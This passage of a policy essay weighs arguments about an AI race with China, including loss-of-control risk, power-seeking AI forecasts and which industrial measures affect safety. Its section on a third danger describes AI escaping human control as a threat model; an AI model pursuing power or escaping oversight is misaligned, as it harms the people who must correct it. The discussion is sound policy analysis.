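Abiri also answers the argument that democracies must build AGI first to make sure it is safe. He replies that others would quickly copy it, citing a leak of Meta's Llama 3. Meta published Llama 3 deliberately, and the model that leaked was the original LLaMA in 2023. The mistake matters because a government project could have much better security than either model had. Some researchers say they need the newest models to solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Abiri replies that they already have such access and have not solved it, but access could be necessary without being sufficient.

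Abiri shows that the usual case for deregulation is weak, especially for testing and security. He doesn't show that every rule does more good than harm, and a long compulsory pause would be much harder to defend on his evidence.

### Three dangers of a race to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) are less concerned with ordinary regulation than with a race to superintelligence. They see three dangers.

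The United States could lose a race with China, since at most one country can win and nothing guarantees that it will be America. By itself, this is a weak argument against racing, because a country that stays out of a race is even less likely to win it. The argument is much stronger if China isn't racing yet, because American haste could then lead China to start racing and win.

A race could also cause a war. Military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a government that felt it was falling behind might let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic missile-launch system known as "Dead Hand". AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could believe that it was stronger and would win. Taiwan adds to the danger because both countries want the advanced chips made there.

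Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack the other's data centres to stop an AI project. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively.

The third danger is that people could lose control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues think AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A race would therefore leave less time for alignment, move researchers and money away from it and make developers more secretive. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Nobody can verify such forecasts, but even a much lower probability would justify substantial caution.

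Of the three dangers, loss of control matters most for national policy, because winning the race would not remove it. An American superintelligence that escaped control would be just as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.

### What if only one side is careful?

One reply is that if the United States holds back and China doesn't, the less careful country will get ahead. Rendall and colleagues partly accept this, writing that developers who ignore safety may reach superintelligence first and that the least cautious of many actors could determine the outcome for everyone.

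The reply works in a simple case. Suppose an American project and a Chinese one each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and neither affects the other. The chance of at least one disaster is then 19 per cent. If the United States reduces its risk to 2 per cent and China does nothing, that chance falls to about 12 per cent.

Now suppose that only the first project to succeed matters, because it will dominate everything afterwards. If American caution lets China finish first, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, the same as if the United States had rushed and won, so the United States has lost the race without reducing the risk. One-sided restraint therefore helps only if the United States can be careful and still finish first, or if China becomes more careful too.

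Whether one-sided restraint makes sense therefore depends largely on whether an AI developer can gain a lead that rivals can't close. Evidence from 2023 to 2026 suggests not, since other developers soon matched each new model. On that evidence, most American safety measures are worth taking whatever China does. People who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, have a better reason to worry about coming second, but they also have the most reason to worry about losing control of AI.

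Whether competition with China is a reason against restraint also depends on the kind of restraint. Guarding model weights helps a country keep its lead, so China's behaviour is no reason to avoid it. Testing a finished model delays its release by weeks. Stopping all large training runs for several years could eliminate the lead entirely, and would be hard to justify without an agreement that both sides could verify.

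Rendall and colleagues also suggest that American researchers could develop methods for keeping AI under control and share them with everyone, including China. The United States could do this unilaterally, and it need not slow the country down. Sharing makes sense because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. If one country solves the problem, the others will probably copy the solution. The main drawback, as with other shared safety methods, is that the methods could have military uses.

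### Problems that have nothing to do with China

A government that organises policy around China may neglect problems that China didn't cause and can't solve. An American criminal could use an American model to make a pathogen, or an American company's AI agent could hack a hospital in Ohio. Beating China wouldn't prevent either of these, and it wouldn't solve problems outside AI such as housing costs, drug-resistant infections and the federal debt.

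Research would suffer in less obvious ways. ITIF wants federal research money to serve strategic industries and directly benefit firms in the United States. In the 1960s the biologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, a subject that no list of strategic industries would have included. An enzyme from one of those bacteria later made it practical for laboratories everywhere to copy DNA, a technique the biotechnology industry depends on.

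Supporters reply that rivalry gets Congress to pay for things the country needs anyway, which is probably the best argument for emphasising competition with China so heavily. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which financed student loans and the teaching of science and languages. Few politicians would have voted for so much money just to improve schools.

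But support that depends on a rival can disappear quickly. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by 1975, after Americans had reached the Moon. Some programmes succeeded without a rival, including one of CSIS's own examples, rural electrification, which brought power to farms in the 1930s and 1940s because people there wanted it.

### Which industrial measures make AI less safe?

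Most measures that would strengthen American industry would not make AI less safe. The exceptions are mainly those that weaken rules for developers or pay them to develop AI faster.

| Measure | Likely effect on AI safety |
|---|---|
| Rare earth refineries, batteries and machine tools | Almost none |
| Chip factories outside Taiwan | Little direct effect; may make a war over Taiwan less damaging |
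| Visas for foreign engineers and scientists | Probably good, since safety work needs them too, if companies guard their secrets |
| Faster permits for power lines and data centres | Small cost, unless the government drops safety conditions to speed things up |
| Controls on chip exports | Uncertain: they may preserve a lead but also increase hostility |
| American open-weight models to replace Chinese ones | A real cost if the models have dangerous abilities, because developers can't recall them |
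| Cancelling state AI laws without a federal replacement | A direct cost |
| A crash programme for AGI | Potentially the largest cost |

Replacing Chinese open-weight models with American ones is the hardest case. It is the first recommendation from the House Homeland Security Committee and its partners, and it would reduce American dependence on China. A model that answers customers' questions or writes ordinary code carries little risk, but American developers may have to publish increasingly capable models to compete with the best Chinese ones. Testing models for biological and cyber abilities before release would keep most of the commercial benefit and avoid the worst risks.

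Washington could also use industrial support to make AI safer. The CHIPS Act already forbids companies that take its grants from greatly expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all accepted that condition. Congress could likewise require AI developers that want federal land, fast permits or large Pentagon contracts to secure their model weights and let outsiders test their models. Biden's 2025 order on data centres set similar conditions, but Trump removed them.
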